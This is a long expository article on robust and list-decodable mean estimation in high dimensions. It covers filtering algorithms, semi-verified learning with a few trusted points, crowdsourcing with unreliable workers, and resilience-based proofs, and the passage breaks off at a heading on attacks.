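# Robust mean estimation in high dimensions when only a small fraction of the data is honest

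## Honest points, bad points and why one estimate is not enough

Robust mean estimation is the problem of estimating the average of a distribution when some of the data did not come from it. It is among the oldest problems in robust statistics, a field that goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) lists ordinary causes of wrong data, such as equipment failure, data entry mistakes and a subpopulation that a medical study overlooked. Wrong data can also be deliberate, as when an attacker plants fake examples in a machine learning system's training set. For most of the field's history, researchers assumed that only a small minority of the data was wrong. In a harder version of the problem, only a tenth or a hundredth of the data is honest. No method can then guarantee a single good estimate, but it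 is still possible to produce a short list that contains one.

In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) consider n data points in d-dimensional space. An unknown αn of these points are honest, meaning they are drawn independently from a distribution whose mean μ we want to estimate. The remaining fraction η = 1 − α of the data is bad and can be anything, including noise, draws from another distribution, or points an adversary chose to hide μ. The error of an estimate is its Euclidean distance from μ.

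The adversary is mostly a way of stating a worst case. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) point out in *Lecture 15*, notes from an MIT course, that a guarantee against an adversary also holds when a statistician's model is slightly wrong. If the real distribution differs from the assumed one in only a small fraction of its probability, the draws that do not fit count as bad points, even if nobody corrupted the data on purpose.

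Most of the theory relies on the mean and the covariance matrix. The mean of a set of n points in d dimensions is their average, coordinate by coordinate. The covariance matrix Σ is a d × d table that describes their spread in every direction. If v is a vector of length one, the position of a point x along v is v·x, and the variance of these n positions is vᵀΣv. The largest eigenvalue of Σ is the largest variance in any direction, and the matching eigenvector is the direction where it occurs. A computer can find both quickly even when d is in the thousands.

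"Bounded covariance" means that the honest distribution has variance at most σ² in every direction. This weak assumption allows skewed distributions and heavy tails. A much stronger assumption is that the honest points follow a spherical Gaussian, a bell curve with variance σ² in every direction. With n clean points from a spherical Gaussian, the plain average has error about σ√(d/n), and no estimator does better by more than a constant factor.

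### What the adversary may do

Papers differ on how much the adversary knows. In Huber's 1964 model, the bad points are independent draws from a fixed distribution chosen without seeing the honest points. Other models let the adversary inspect the honest points first. This gives the adversary only a limited advantage, because an algorithm can keep a random subset of a large data set, and an adversary who acted before the subset was drawn cannot coordinate the bad points that end up in it. For this reason, Hopkins and colleagues treat the two kinds of adversary as equivalent for many tasks, provided the algorithm gets polynomially more data. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) states the general claim in its title.

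Deletion is more serious because it lets the adversary choose which honest points remain. An add-only adversary leaves every honest point in the sample and adds bad ones. A replacing adversary starts with a clean sample of n points and replaces ηn points of its choice with bad ones. Choosing what remains gives it little extra power at η = 0.01, but at η = 0.9 it could keep only the tenth of the sample that lies furthest out in one direction. The remaining honest points would then look nothing like a sample from the honest distribution.

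In the add-only setting of Charikar and colleagues, all αn honest points are present and are independent draws. This is the relevant model when most of the data is bad. Work on a bad minority usually lets the adversary replace honest points. The literature uses "strong contamination" for three different models. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019), it means replacement. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues use it for an add-only adversary who has seen the honest points, and the MIT notes give it as another name for Huber's model, which is weaker than the other two.

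### Why the obvious remedies fail

A single point placed far enough away can make the plain average arbitrarily wrong. In one dimension, the median avoids this problem. If a bad minority sits far to the right, the median of all the data is an honest point a little to the right of the honest median. Gaussian points are dense near their centre, so a small shift in rank is also a small shift in distance. For small η, the median moves by at most about 1.25ησ, no matter where the bad points are. If the honest distribution is known only to have bounded variance, one can remove the top and bottom 2η fractions of the points and average the rest. University of Washington's *Lecture 1* (2025) proves an error of order σ√η for this trimmed mean.

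Neither fix extends to many dimensions in the obvious way. If we take the median of each coordinate separately, each is off by order ησ, and by Pythagoras the d errors combine to order ησ√d. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can have just as large an error if the bad points all lie off to one side.

The trouble with discarding points that lie too far from the centre is that honest points lie far from it too. The squared distance of a Gaussian point from μ is a sum of d squares, each with expectation σ², so it is about dσ², and the distance is about σ√d. This distance varies very little. With d = 10,000, nearly every honest point is between 97σ and 103σ from the mean. The honest data therefore form a thin shell with almost no points in the middle.

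So a test based on distance has to accept every point out to about σ√d. The adversary can place its ηn points at that distance from μ, all in the same direction. They all pass the test, and together they shift the average by ησ√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.1, the shift is 10σ. This is a hundred times the ordinary sampling error with a million data points, which is roughly 0.1σ, and collecting more data does not reduce the shift.

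Some estimators withstand this attack, and the best known is the Tukey median. The depth of a location is the smallest share of the data that lies on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest location. The true mean has depth of at least about 1/2 − η, because every cut through it leaves half of the honest distribution on either side. For Gaussian data, a location much further than order ησ from the mean has a cut that leaves too few points on one side for it to be the deepest, so the error is of order ησ in any dimension. But University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) cites a proof that computing the Tukey median is NP-hard in general, and the straightforward substitute, a one-dimensional estimate along each of a dense set of directions, needs a number of directions exponential in d. In 2016, Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, and separately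 Lai, Rao and Vempala, published the first methods that were both reasonably accurate and reasonably fast.

### The filter for a bad minority

The solution relies on the fact that most bad points do no harm. If the adversary scatters its points over the shell in random directions, nobody can tell them from honest ones, but their effects on the average cancel. To move the average far, their effects have to line up in one direction, which increases the variance in that direction. *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, a textbook chapter, gives the calculation. If a fraction η of the points shifts the average by δ along some direction v, those points must lie, on average, at least δ/η from the true mean along v, so they add at least η·(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance in that direction.

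In the attack above, δ is 10σ and η is 0.1. The variance along the direction of attack is about 900σ², compared with σ² for honest data. No single point's length looks unusual, but the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is enough to reveal the attack.

Conversely, if the variance is at most a constant times σ² in every direction, then δ²/η is at most of order σ², so δ is at most of order σ√η. An algorithm can therefore certify that the average is good by checking that the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is small, without knowing which points are bad.

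The filter is a loop around this check:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points that remain.
2. If the largest eigenvalue is no more than a constant times σ², stop and return the mean.
3. Otherwise take the eigenvector v of that eigenvalue and score the points by their squared distance from the current mean along v.
4. Remove points with high scores, and go back to the first step.

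In step 4, the filter will generally remove some honest points, but it needs to remove at least as many bad ones. Since there are only ηn bad points, the number of honest points lost then stays of that order too. For bounded covariance, Diakonikolas and Kane achieve this in expectation by deleting points at random. Their algorithm sets every score outside the ηn highest to zero and deletes each point with probability proportional to its score. If η is below a small constant, the bad points hold at least half of the total score whenever the eigenvalue is too large, so the algorithm removes at least as many bad points as honest ones in expectation. It always deletes the point with the highest score, so the loop must end.

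In the attack with d = 10,000, the average is 10σ from μ, so the bad points are 90σ from the average along v. Each scores about 8,100σ², compared with about 100σ² for a typical honest point. The bad points make up a tenth of the data but have nine tenths of the total score, and one round of filtering removes them. If a cleverer adversary spread its points over several directions, the filter would need several rounds.

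Two sources of error remain after filtering. By the certificate, the surviving bad points can shift the average by at most order σ√η. The filter also removes a fraction of order η of the honest points, which shifts the honest average by order σ√η as well. Given about d/η data points, up to logarithmic factors, the filter's error is therefore of order σ√η and does not depend on d. At η = 0.1, this is a constant times 0.32σ, compared with 10σ for the average after a length test.

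Under bounded covariance, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times σ√η, even in one dimension. Suppose one distribution always gives 0, and another gives 0 with probability 1 − η and σ/√η with probability η. The second has mean σ√η and variance below σ². If an adversary adds points at σ/√η to data from the first until they make up a fraction η of the total, the result looks like honest data from the second, so no method can tell whether the true mean is 0 or σ√η.

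For Gaussian data the error can be smaller, but how small depends on whether the adversary can delete points. According to Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, the known efficient algorithms reach an error of order ησ√log(1/η) against an adversary who replaces points, and of order ησ against one who can only add them. The MIT notes give the rate ησ for replacement as well, which is too generous.

The extra factor comes from the tails of the bell curve. Along any one direction, about a fraction η of honest points lie further out than roughly σ√log(1/η). Bad points at that distance only thicken the expected tail, so a filter that checks one direction at a time cannot safely remove them, and they shift the average by ησ√log(1/η). The 2017 algorithm in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* examines many orthogonal directions together. An honest point may be far out along one of them but rarely along many,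 so the algorithm can remove the bad points' influence everywhere except in a subspace of few dimensions, where exhaustive search is feasible. Its error is within a factor of about √2 of the best possible. The analysis assumes that the honest points are not removed or altered.

When honest points can be replaced, there is evidence that the factor √log(1/η) cannot be removed in reasonable time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, consider algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages, including the filter and nearly every other method known for such problems. They build distributions that are exactly Gaussian in all directions but a hidden one, where the shape differs but the lower moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) match those of a Gaussian. High-dimensional space has exponentially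 many nearly perpendicular directions in which to hide the difference, so an algorithm of this class needs more than polynomial time to reach error ησ. The bound limits only computation, since the Tukey median would reach this error from the same data. In practice the factor is modest, about 1.5 at η = 0.1 and 2.1 at η = 0.01.

### When half the data are bad

All of these guarantees need η to be below one half, and most need it well below. To see why they fail at one half, suppose half the data form a cloud around some point μ and the other half form a cloud of exactly the same shape around −μ. Either cloud could be the honest one, with the other made by an adversary. Both cases produce the same data with the same probabilities, so any algorithm, randomised or not, behaves identically in both. The two candidate means are 2‖μ‖ apart, where ‖μ‖ is the length of μ, so any single answer is at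 least ‖μ‖ from one of them, and the adversary can make ‖μ‖ arbitrarily large.

More data do not help, because they only show both clouds more sharply. The filter does not help either. It would find the huge variance along the line between the clouds, but the overall average lies at 0, halfway between them, so the points of both clouds get the same scores. Charikar and colleagues use this symmetry to explain why a single estimate is not enough once α falls to one half. A smaller α leaves room for more decoys as large and well-shaped as the honest cloud, with nine at α = 0.1. With two clouds, though, the data have narrowed d-dimensional space down to two places, so a list of two answers would be sure to contain a good one, and a single point known to be honest would usually be enough to choose between them.

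## Returning a short list, or using a few trusted points

The goal of list-decodable mean estimation is to return a short list of candidate means, like the centres of the two clouds. An algorithm succeeds with list length m and error ε if it returns at most m candidates and at least one is within distance ε of μ, whatever the bad points are. Because the honest points are random, the guarantee allows a small probability of failure. Charikar and colleagues define the same notion for general learning problems, and also require the algorithm to be efficient.

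The term "list decoding" comes from coding theory. A sender adds redundancy so that any two valid transmissions, called codewords, differ in many places. The receiver of a garbled transmission picks the nearest codeword. If noise has altered too many symbols, several codewords may fit about equally well, and a list decoder returns all of them. In 2008, Balcan, Blum and Vempala applied the idea to clustering, the task of sorting data into groups of similar items, in *A Discriminative Framework for Clustering via Similarity Functions*. Their bounds are of little use in high dimensions. According to Charikar and colleagues, the list for k clusters can have k to the power of order k/γ² entries, where γ is a margin that typically shrinks like 1/√d in d dimensions, so the exponent grows in proportion to d. For high-dimensional means, Charikar and colleagues reduced the list to order 1/α entries,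 with an error that does not depend on d.

### Why the list needs about 1/α entries

A list with fewer than K = ⌊1/α⌋ entries (1/α rounded down) cannot guarantee any finite error, even in one dimension. The University of Washington's *Introduction to list-decodable learning* (2025) proves this by extending the two-cloud example to K Gaussian clouds of the same shape. The clouds lie along a line, with neighbouring centres a distance M apart, and each contains a fraction α of the points. Any leftover points can go anywhere. As with two clouds, the data look the same whichever cloud is honest.

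No candidate can be closer than M/2 to two of the centres, so a list of K − 1 candidates misses at least one centre by M/2 or more. If the cloud around that centre is the honest one, the error is at least M/2, and the adversary can make M arbitrarily large. Randomness helps the algorithm only a little, because every list it draws still misses at least one of the K centres. For at least one choice of the honest cloud, it therefore fails with probability at least 1/K. At α = 0.1, a list of nine candidates fails at least one time in ten in the worst case.

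A list slightly longer than the minimum is enough. Charikar and colleagues' method can return anywhere from about 1/α to 2/α candidates, and its error grows as the list approaches the minimum length.

### A list of random data points

Picking data points at random as candidates produces a list with very little computation. At α = 0.1, the chance that none of 50 random points is honest is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%. In general, a few times 1/α points are enough. University of Washington's *Efficient algorithms for list-decodable mean estimation* (2025) uses 100/α. Under bounded covariance, the squared distance of an honest point from μ averages at most dσ², so by Markov's inequality the point is within 10σ√d of μ at least 99% of the time.

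The lecture leaves shortening this list to 2/α entries as an exercise. One way is to go through the candidates in turn, keeping each one that has at least αn/2 data points within 2R of it, where R = σ√(2d), and is more than 4R from every candidate already kept. The balls of radius 2R around the kept candidates do not overlap, so there are at most 2/α of them. By Markov's inequality again, at least half of the honest points lie within R of μ, so any candidate within R of μ has at least αn/2 data points within 2R of it. The good candidate is therefore either kept or within 4R of one that is, which leaves an error of at most 5R, or about 7σ√d.

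The difficulty is therefore in making the list accurate rather than short. With d = 10,000 and Gaussian data, the closest of the random points is about 100σ from μ. At α = 0.1, the attainable error under bounded covariance is, up to a constant factor, σ/√α ≈ 3.2σ, and it does not grow with d. Random points are competitive only when d is at most about 1/α, which is 10 here. Several algorithms use this by first finding a subspace of roughly that dimension that nearly contains μ.

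Even an accurate list does not show which entry is close to the true mean. In the example with K clouds, each centre is the true mean in one of K cases that fit the data equally well, so further analysis of the same data cannot rank them. The guarantee also allows the other entries to be far from anything of interest. The whole list may be enough for someone who wants to know all the groups in a mixed population, but anyone who needs a single mean must use information from outside the data set.

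### Choosing with trusted points

Charikar and colleagues propose using a little checked data as that outside information. In their semi-verified model, the algorithm receives the usual mostly bad data and k points known to be independent draws from the honest distribution. They took the name from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The model suits crowdsourced data or readings from unreliable sensors, when it is too expensive to check more than a handful of points.

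The trusted points alone give a poor estimate of the mean. The average of k of them has an error of about σ√(d/k), which is 32σ for d = 10,000 and k = 10. Reducing the error to 3.2σ takes 1,000 trusted points, far more than are needed to pick an entry from a list.

Suppose that candidates a and b are a distance D apart, and that a is within ε of μ. Project a trusted point x onto the line through a and b. Bounded covariance limits the variance in every direction, so the projection has standard deviation at most σ. The much larger distance σ√d between x and μ is spread over d directions, and nearly all of it is perpendicular to the line. The mean of the projection is the projection of μ, which is at least D/2 − ε from the midpoint on a's side. The projection of x lands on b's side only if its noise along the line exceeds that margin.

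Checking which side of the midpoint x falls on is the same as checking which candidate is nearer to x. Let d = 10,000, let a be exactly μ, and let b be 20σ away. A Gaussian trusted point will be about 100σ from a and 102σ from b. This small difference is reliable because the noise perpendicular to the line adds the same amount to both squared distances. Only a displacement of more than 10σ along the line toward b could reverse the order. This is why, as Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang remark in their MIT notes, a single clean sample can select the right entry from a list even though it is far too noisy to serve as an estimate of the mean.

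With more than two candidates, the comparisons become a tournament. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, describe a version for Gaussian data:

1. For every pair of candidates at least 4ε apart, project the trusted points onto the line between them and average the positions.
2. Declare the candidate on that side of the midpoint the winner of the pair.
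3. Return any candidate that has lost no comparison.

In each of its comparisons, the good candidate has a margin of at least 4ε/2 − ε = ε. If it wins them all, every candidate 4ε or more away from it has lost at least once, so the candidate returned is within 4ε of the good one and within 5ε of μ. Chen and colleagues give a looser bound of 8ε. The few trusted points may not be enough to distinguish candidates less than 4ε apart, but confusing them adds little error.

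The good candidate must win up to m − 1 comparisons. The chance of losing each one falls exponentially with the number of trusted points, so on the order of log m points are enough to keep the total risk small. With ten candidates, ε = 3.2σ and Gaussian data, a single trusted point gets a comparison wrong with probability at most 0.08%, so all nine comparisons are correct more than 99% of the time. If the honest distribution has only bounded variance, a trusted point can fall on the wrong side with probability up to 1/11, and a majority vote among seven trusted points brings the total risk below 2%. The error is at most 16σ, and it gets that large only if a decoy lies close to the good candidate. Averaging the same seven points gives an error of 38σ at d = 10,000 and 380σ at d = 1,000,000, while the tournament's bound stays at 16σ.

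All of this assumes that the adversary has not seen the trusted points. The noise along the line is only σ because the line does not depend on x. An adversary who knew x could centre a decoy cloud on it, and the decoy would then be closer to x than any other candidate. No selection rule can fix this. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, describe an adversary who computes the average of the trusted points and reflects half of the honest data through it. This produces two clouds on opposite sides of the trusted average, equally far from it, and nothing in either data set shows which is the right one. The trusted data then give no better estimate than their own average. In practice, as Zhao and Wan argue, it should often be possible to collect a few checked points without an attacker seeing them.

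### Replacing trusted points by guesses

The reduction also works in the other direction. Suppose a method uses k trusted points to find the mean, but none are available. We can draw k points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as trusted. They are all honest with probability about α^k, so if we draw a few times (1/α)^k such sets, at least one very likely contains only honest points. Running the method once with each set then gives a list that contains a good estimate. At α = 0.1, this takes a few dozen runs if k = 1 and a few thousand if k = 3.

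Charikar and colleagues use the two reductions to treat the models as roughly interchangeable, and they state most of their results for lists. But converting from a list to trusted points and back makes the list longer. Choosing from a list of 1/α candidates takes about log(1/α) trusted points, and replacing those points with guesses gives a list of about (1/α)^log(1/α) candidates. At α = 0.1, the list grows from 10 candidates to about 200, and the gap widens quickly as α shrinks.

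In some problems, a short list is not available. Charikar and colleagues' general algorithm fits a parameter vector w by minimising an average loss. In the special case of mean estimation, the loss is the squared distance to each point, which curves upwards in every direction, so the good answers cluster tightly enough to list. For flatter losses, the algorithm only narrows w down to an ellipsoid. If w was initially confined to a ball of radius r, the squared semi-axes of the ball add up to dr², and those of the ellipsoid add up to order r²/α. When the loss depends on a data point x only through the product w·x and does not change too steeply, one verified point can be enough to find a good w in the ellipsoid. The excess loss is then proportional to r/√α, compared with r√d for the full ball. Linear classification does not benefit, because the ellipsoid bound is weaker than what the trivial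 choice w = 0 already achieves.

Zhao and Wan do not return a list. They study federated learning, in which many machines each compute an update to a shared model from local data and send it to a central server. Each update is a vector with one entry per model parameter, so d is very large, and attackers may control more than half of the machines. Earlier defences for this case also used a small clean data set, but according to Zhao and Wan, the error of those defences is still of order √(d/k), hardly better than ignoring the other machines.

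Zhao and Wan's algorithm filters the untrusted updates until at most p directions can still have large variance. It uses the mean of the trusted points within that p-dimensional subspace and the mean of the surviving updates in all other directions, so the trusted points' noise enters in only p directions. With p = 100 and ten trusted points, that noise is about 3.2σ, a tenth of what the same ten points give in 10,000 dimensions. Zhao and Wan consider going through a list needlessly complicated and wasteful of samples. They also prove lower bounds for bounded covariance and report that their method's error matches them. Their error bound is larger when the adversary can choose which honest points remain.

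### Workers who each rate a few items

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, study a semi-verified problem with n items, each with a true yes-or-no value, and a large pool of workers who each rate only r items, picked at random. A fraction α of the workers is reliable, meaning that each of their answers is independently wrong with probability at most p < 1/2. The others can answer however they like, and one person may control them all. The learner also gets the true values of a few random items.

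They suggest market research as one use. Suppose a company has a large survey of product ratings that did not record which respondents were students, and now wants to know what students think. It could hire a few students to rate a small number of products, then use their ratings and the old survey to estimate students' opinions on all the products.

Meister and Valiant proved that this works whenever α is greater than 1/(2 − 2p)^r and the number of workers is at least of order n^r, up to logarithmic factors. Each additional item per worker divides the required share of reliable workers by 2 − 2p, which is 2 if reliable workers make no mistakes, but multiplies the required number of workers by about n. The number of verified answers depends on r and on the fraction ε of items that the learner may get wrong, but not on n.

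| Items per worker (r) | α must exceed, if p = 0 | α must exceed, if p = 0.1 | Workers needed for n = 1,000, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 31% | 10⁶ |
| 5 | 3.1% | 5.3% | 10¹⁵ |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.28% | 10³⁰ |

The proof works with one set of r items at a time. A worker who rates these items gives one of 2^r possible answer patterns. A reliable worker gives the correct pattern with probability at least (1 − p)^r, so that pattern's share among all workers is at least α(1 − p)^r. The condition on α makes this greater than 1/2^r. The learner rules out every pattern whose share is 1/2^r or less. The correct pattern remains, and at least one other is ruled out, because the 2^r shares add up to one and cannot all exceed 1/2^r.

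Every set of r items thus excludes at least one combination of values. A result from combinatorics then implies that there are at most e(r + 1)(2e/ε)^r representatives such that every assignment of values to the n items that respects these exclusions is within εn items of one of them. These representatives again form a short list, whose length does not depend on n, and the verified answers are used to choose from it. In the simplest example, all items are true and every pair of items allows only "both true" or "both false". The list then has two entries, all true and all false, and one verified answer is enough to identify the correct one.

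The threshold for α cannot be lowered. If α equals 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the reliable workers give the correct pattern a share of exactly 1/2^r, and the others can arrange their answers so that all patterns are equally common in every set of r items, which leaves no information in the survey. Some errors are also unavoidable. If the only excluded pattern is "all r false", up to r − 1 of the n items could be false, and finding them would mean verifying a constant fraction of all items.

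The method tolerates a remarkable share of bad workers. Standard methods for recommendation systems approximate the table of ratings by a low-rank matrix, and Meister and Valiant argue that with r ratings per worker these methods could separate at most about r groups. But the most striking cases are impractical, because no survey has 10³⁰ respondents, and for 1,000 items even r = 3 would take about a billion. The number of verified answers needed does not grow with n, but it is not small. The fast algorithm, which runs in time proportional to n, needs on the order of 2^(2r)/ε of them, or about ten million for r = 10 and ε = 0.1. Choosing directly from the list of representatives would take a few hundred, up to a constant factor, but seems to need time of at least n^r. Earlier crowdsourcing work needed only about as many workers as items, but each worker had to rate on the order of 1/(ε⁴α³)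 items.

### How much the untrusted data can add

The best way to combine many bad data points with a few good ones is still unclear. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade, 2025) generalizes the question by giving each data point its own known probability of being bad. The semi-verified model is the extreme case in which this probability is zero for a few points and close to one for the rest.

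For Gaussian data in one dimension, and for distributions confined to a ball of fixed radius, they show that a crude rule is optimal up to a constant factor. The rule discards every point whose probability of being bad is above a chosen threshold t and applies a standard estimator to the rest. If N(t) points remain, the squared error is of order 1/N(t) + t², in units of the variance or of the squared radius. Applied to semi-verified data, the rule keeps the trusted points and discards all the others. In one dimension this loses nothing important, since a single trusted point is typically within σ of the mean, which is closer than the σ/√α achievable from the untrusted data.

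In d dimensions the term 1/N(t) becomes d/N(t), and with k trusted points the rule's error is σ√(d/k), the same as that of their plain average. The tournament shows that this can be far from optimal. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that, for Gaussian data in many dimensions, their upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d. They suspect that neither bound is right in general and conclude that the high-dimensional case needs a new measure of robustness.

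With the simple methods, a handful of trusted points is enough to choose an entry from a list accurate to σ/√α. Adding more brings little improvement until there are about αd of them, when their plain average becomes equally accurate. For d = 10,000 and α = 0.1, this means that going from about ten trusted points to about 1,000 barely improves the estimate. Chen and colleagues, who cite the optimal rate for semi-verified learning as an open question, narrow this range for Gaussian data by using longer and more accurate lists. The number of trusted points needed to select an answer from these lists, with any error ε chosen in advance, does not depend on d.

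## Why bad points that shift the mean can be separated

A short list can be accurate only if an adversary who controls nine tenths of the data cannot completely hide the honest tenth. Charikar and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect that the adversary cannot. Bad points that resemble the honest ones can bias the answer only a little, so any that pull it far away must look different, and an algorithm can put them in a separate cluster.

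To turn this intuition about groups of points into a proof, we need to know how much bias counts as "a little" and how different a group must be before an algorithm can separate it. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) settled both questions in *Resilience* using one property of the honest points.

### Resilience

A set of points is (ρ, η)-resilient if deleting any fraction η of them moves the mean by at most ρ. The incomes in a village with one billionaire are not resilient, because leaving out the billionaire greatly lowers the average.

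Resilience also limits how far the mean of a small part of the set can be from the mean of the whole set. The mean of the whole set is a weighted average of the mean of the deleted points and the mean of the rest, so these two means lie on opposite sides of it. If deleting a fraction β of the points moves the mean by ρ, the mean of the deleted points is ρ(1 − β)/β from the original mean, in the opposite direction. For β = 2.5%, this distance is 39ρ. Let r(β) be the largest distance between the mean of the whole set and the mean of any part that contains at least a fraction β of it.

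Bounded covariance is enough to limit r(β). Suppose a set S has mean m and variance at most σ² in every direction. Let T be any subset containing a fraction β of the points in S, and let v be the unit vector pointing from m towards the mean of T.

1. The distance between the two means is the average of v·(x − m) over the points x in T.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of this average is at most the average of (v·(x − m))² over T.
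3. Squares are never negative and T is a fraction β of S, so the average over T is at most 1/β times the average over S.
4. The average over S is the variance of S along v, which is at most σ².

The distance is therefore at most σ/√β. This bound does not depend on the dimension, because only the direction v matters. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical honest point is 100σ from the mean, but the average of any 2.5% of the honest points is within 6.3σ of it. For that average to be further away, the points would all have to lie far out in the same direction, which the variance bound rules out. A slightly more careful calculation improves the bound to σ√((1 − β)/β), which is much smaller when β is close to one.

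When the bad points are a minority, this leads to a single estimate. Suppose η = 0.1 and we find 90% of the data with variance at most σ² in every direction. The honest points are also 90% of the data, so the two sets share at least 80% of the data, or eight ninths of each set. By the more careful bound, each set's mean is within 0.36σ of the mean of the shared part, so the mean of our set is at most 0.71σ from the mean of the honest points, whichever 90% we found.

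### A list from disjoint groups

When α is below one half, two groups of αn points may share no points. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore use a collection of groups that together cover most of the honest points. Let m be the mean of the αn honest points, and let r = r(α/4), so that any subset containing a fraction α/4 of the honest points has its mean within r of m.

Consider groups of αn/2 points, which may be honest, bad or mixed. Call a group tight if there is a centre c such that every part containing at least a fraction α/2 of the group has its mean within r of c. The centre does not have to be the group's own mean. The proof then has four steps:

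1. Choose tight groups with no points in common until it is impossible to add another. Each contains αn/2 of the n points, so there are at most 2/α groups.
2. Fewer than αn/2 honest points remain outside the groups. If there were more, we could form a new group from αn/2 of them. A fraction α/2 of this group would be α²n/4 points, which is a fraction α/4 of all honest points, so its mean would be within r of m. The new group would therefore be tight with centre m, and we could have added it.
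3. More than αn/2 honest points are therefore inside the groups. As there are at most 2/α groups, at least one contains more than α²n/4 honest points.
4. These points make up more than a fraction α/2 of their group and more than a fraction α/4 of the honest points. Their mean is within r of the group's centre c and also within r of m, so c is within 2r of m.

The centres form a list of at most 2/α candidates, and at least one of them is within 2r of the honest mean. For a million data points and α = 0.1, there are 100,000 honest points and at most 20 groups of 50,000. At least one group contains more than 2,500 honest points, which is over 5% of the group and over 2.5% of the honest points. The definitions of tightness and r cover parts that small, so the group's centre must be within 2r of the honest mean.

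The University of Washington's lecture notes give a shorter version of this proof, in which the groups have to be resilient around their own means with the same ρ as the honest set. A footnote mentions a "small subtlety" and leaves it to the reader. The problem is probably in step 2, because part of a resilient set can be less resilient than the whole. Suppose that deleting 2,500 of the 100,000 honest points moves their mean by at most ρ. Deleting the same 2,500 from a group of only 50,000 can move the mean about twice as far. The honest points left at the end might then fail the test for a new group, so there would be no contradiction. Tightness avoids this problem because it only requires the means of small parts to be near a common centre. Any half of the honest points meets this requirement with the same centre m and the same r.

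### The error for bounded covariance

If the honest points have variance at most σ² in every direction, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives r ≤ σ/√(α/4) = 2σ/√α. The error is then at most 4σ/√α, or 12.6σ at α = 0.1, with a list of at most 20 candidates. Steinhardt and colleagues state a general bound of 16ρ/α, where ρ is the largest shift from deleting a fraction α/4 of the honest points. This bound is about 26σ at α = 0.1. It is looser because it also covers sets that are resilient around a point other than their own mean. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) that the rate σ/√α is the best possible up to a constant factor.

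So far, the variance bound has applied to the honest points in the data set. The usual assumption instead bounds the variance of the distribution they come from, and a heavy-tailed distribution can produce a few honest points so far out that the variance of the sample is much larger than σ². Charikar and colleagues show that if there are at least d honest points, then with high probability some subset containing at least half of them has variance at most 24σ² around μ in every direction. The proof can treat the remaining honest points as bad.

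This changes only the constants, but by a lot. At α = 0.1, the list can have up to 40 candidates and the error bound rises to 88σ. In 10,000 dimensions, this is hardly better than the 100σ that randomly chosen data points achieve. When there are many more honest points than dimensions, the variance of the sample approaches that of the distribution, and the error bound returns to about 12.6σ plus the ordinary sampling error of m.

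### The error for Gaussian data

For Gaussian data, r grows much more slowly as α shrinks. Among subsets of a given size, the one whose mean is furthest from m consists of the outermost points in some direction. In a large Gaussian sample, the outermost 2.5% of points in a direction lie more than 1.96σ from the mean, and their average distance along that direction is 2.34σ. At α = 0.1, the error is therefore at most twice that distance, or 4.7σ.

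A bound for any α comes from replacing the squares in the Cauchy–Schwarz argument by exponentials, which grow faster and so penalise distant points more. Steinhardt and colleagues use this calculation for discrete distributions. Let t be the average of v·(x − m) over a part T that contains a fraction β of the honest points, and let λ be any positive number. The exponential curves upwards, so exp(λt) is at most the average of exp(λv·(x − m)) over T. This is at most 1/β times the average over all honest points, which for a large Gaussian sample is about exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

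t ≤ log(1/β)/λ + λσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log(1/β))/σ, where it equals σ√(2 log(1/β)). With β = α/4, the error is at most 2σ√(2 log(4/α)), which is of order σ√log(1/α). At α = 0.1, this bound is 5.4σ, slightly worse than the direct calculation. At α = 0.001, the bound is 8.1σ, compared with 126σ under bounded covariance.

Intermediate assumptions give intermediate error rates. If the average of |v·(x − μ)|ᵏ is at most σᵏ in every direction, for some k ≥ 2, the same argument with k-th powers gives an error of order σ/α^(1/k). According to Steinhardt and colleagues, about d^1.5 honest points are enough for a sample to have the necessary resilience at a fixed α, whereas the k-th powers need about d^(k/2) points for their sample averages to be close to their true values. They believe d log d points would be enough for resilience.

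Gaussian data also allow a more geometric proof, which Chen and colleagues derive from the work of Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart. Suppose the data are unlimited. Call a location a possible mean if a Gaussian cloud with a fraction α of the data could be centred there without being denser than the data at any point. The true mean is one such location. Pick possible means that are all at least a distance D from each other, and divide space into cells according to which pick is nearest. If D is large enough, each cloud has at least half of its mass in its own cell, so each cell contains at least a fraction α/2 of the data and there are at most 2/α cells. If we keep picking until every possible mean is within D of a pick, the picks form a list with error at most D.

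Chen and colleagues take D = 10σ√log(1/α), which is 15σ at α = 0.1, and bound the list by 4/α. At α = 0.1, a direct calculation shows that D = 4σ is enough to limit the list to 20 centres. A point from one cloud is nearer to a particular other centre only if it lies more than 2σ out in that direction, which happens with probability at most 2.3%. If there were 21 centres, each cloud would lose at most 46% of its mass to the other 20 cells, so each cell would contain at least 5.4% of the data. The 21 cells together would then contain more than 100% of the data, which is impossible.

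### Three attacks

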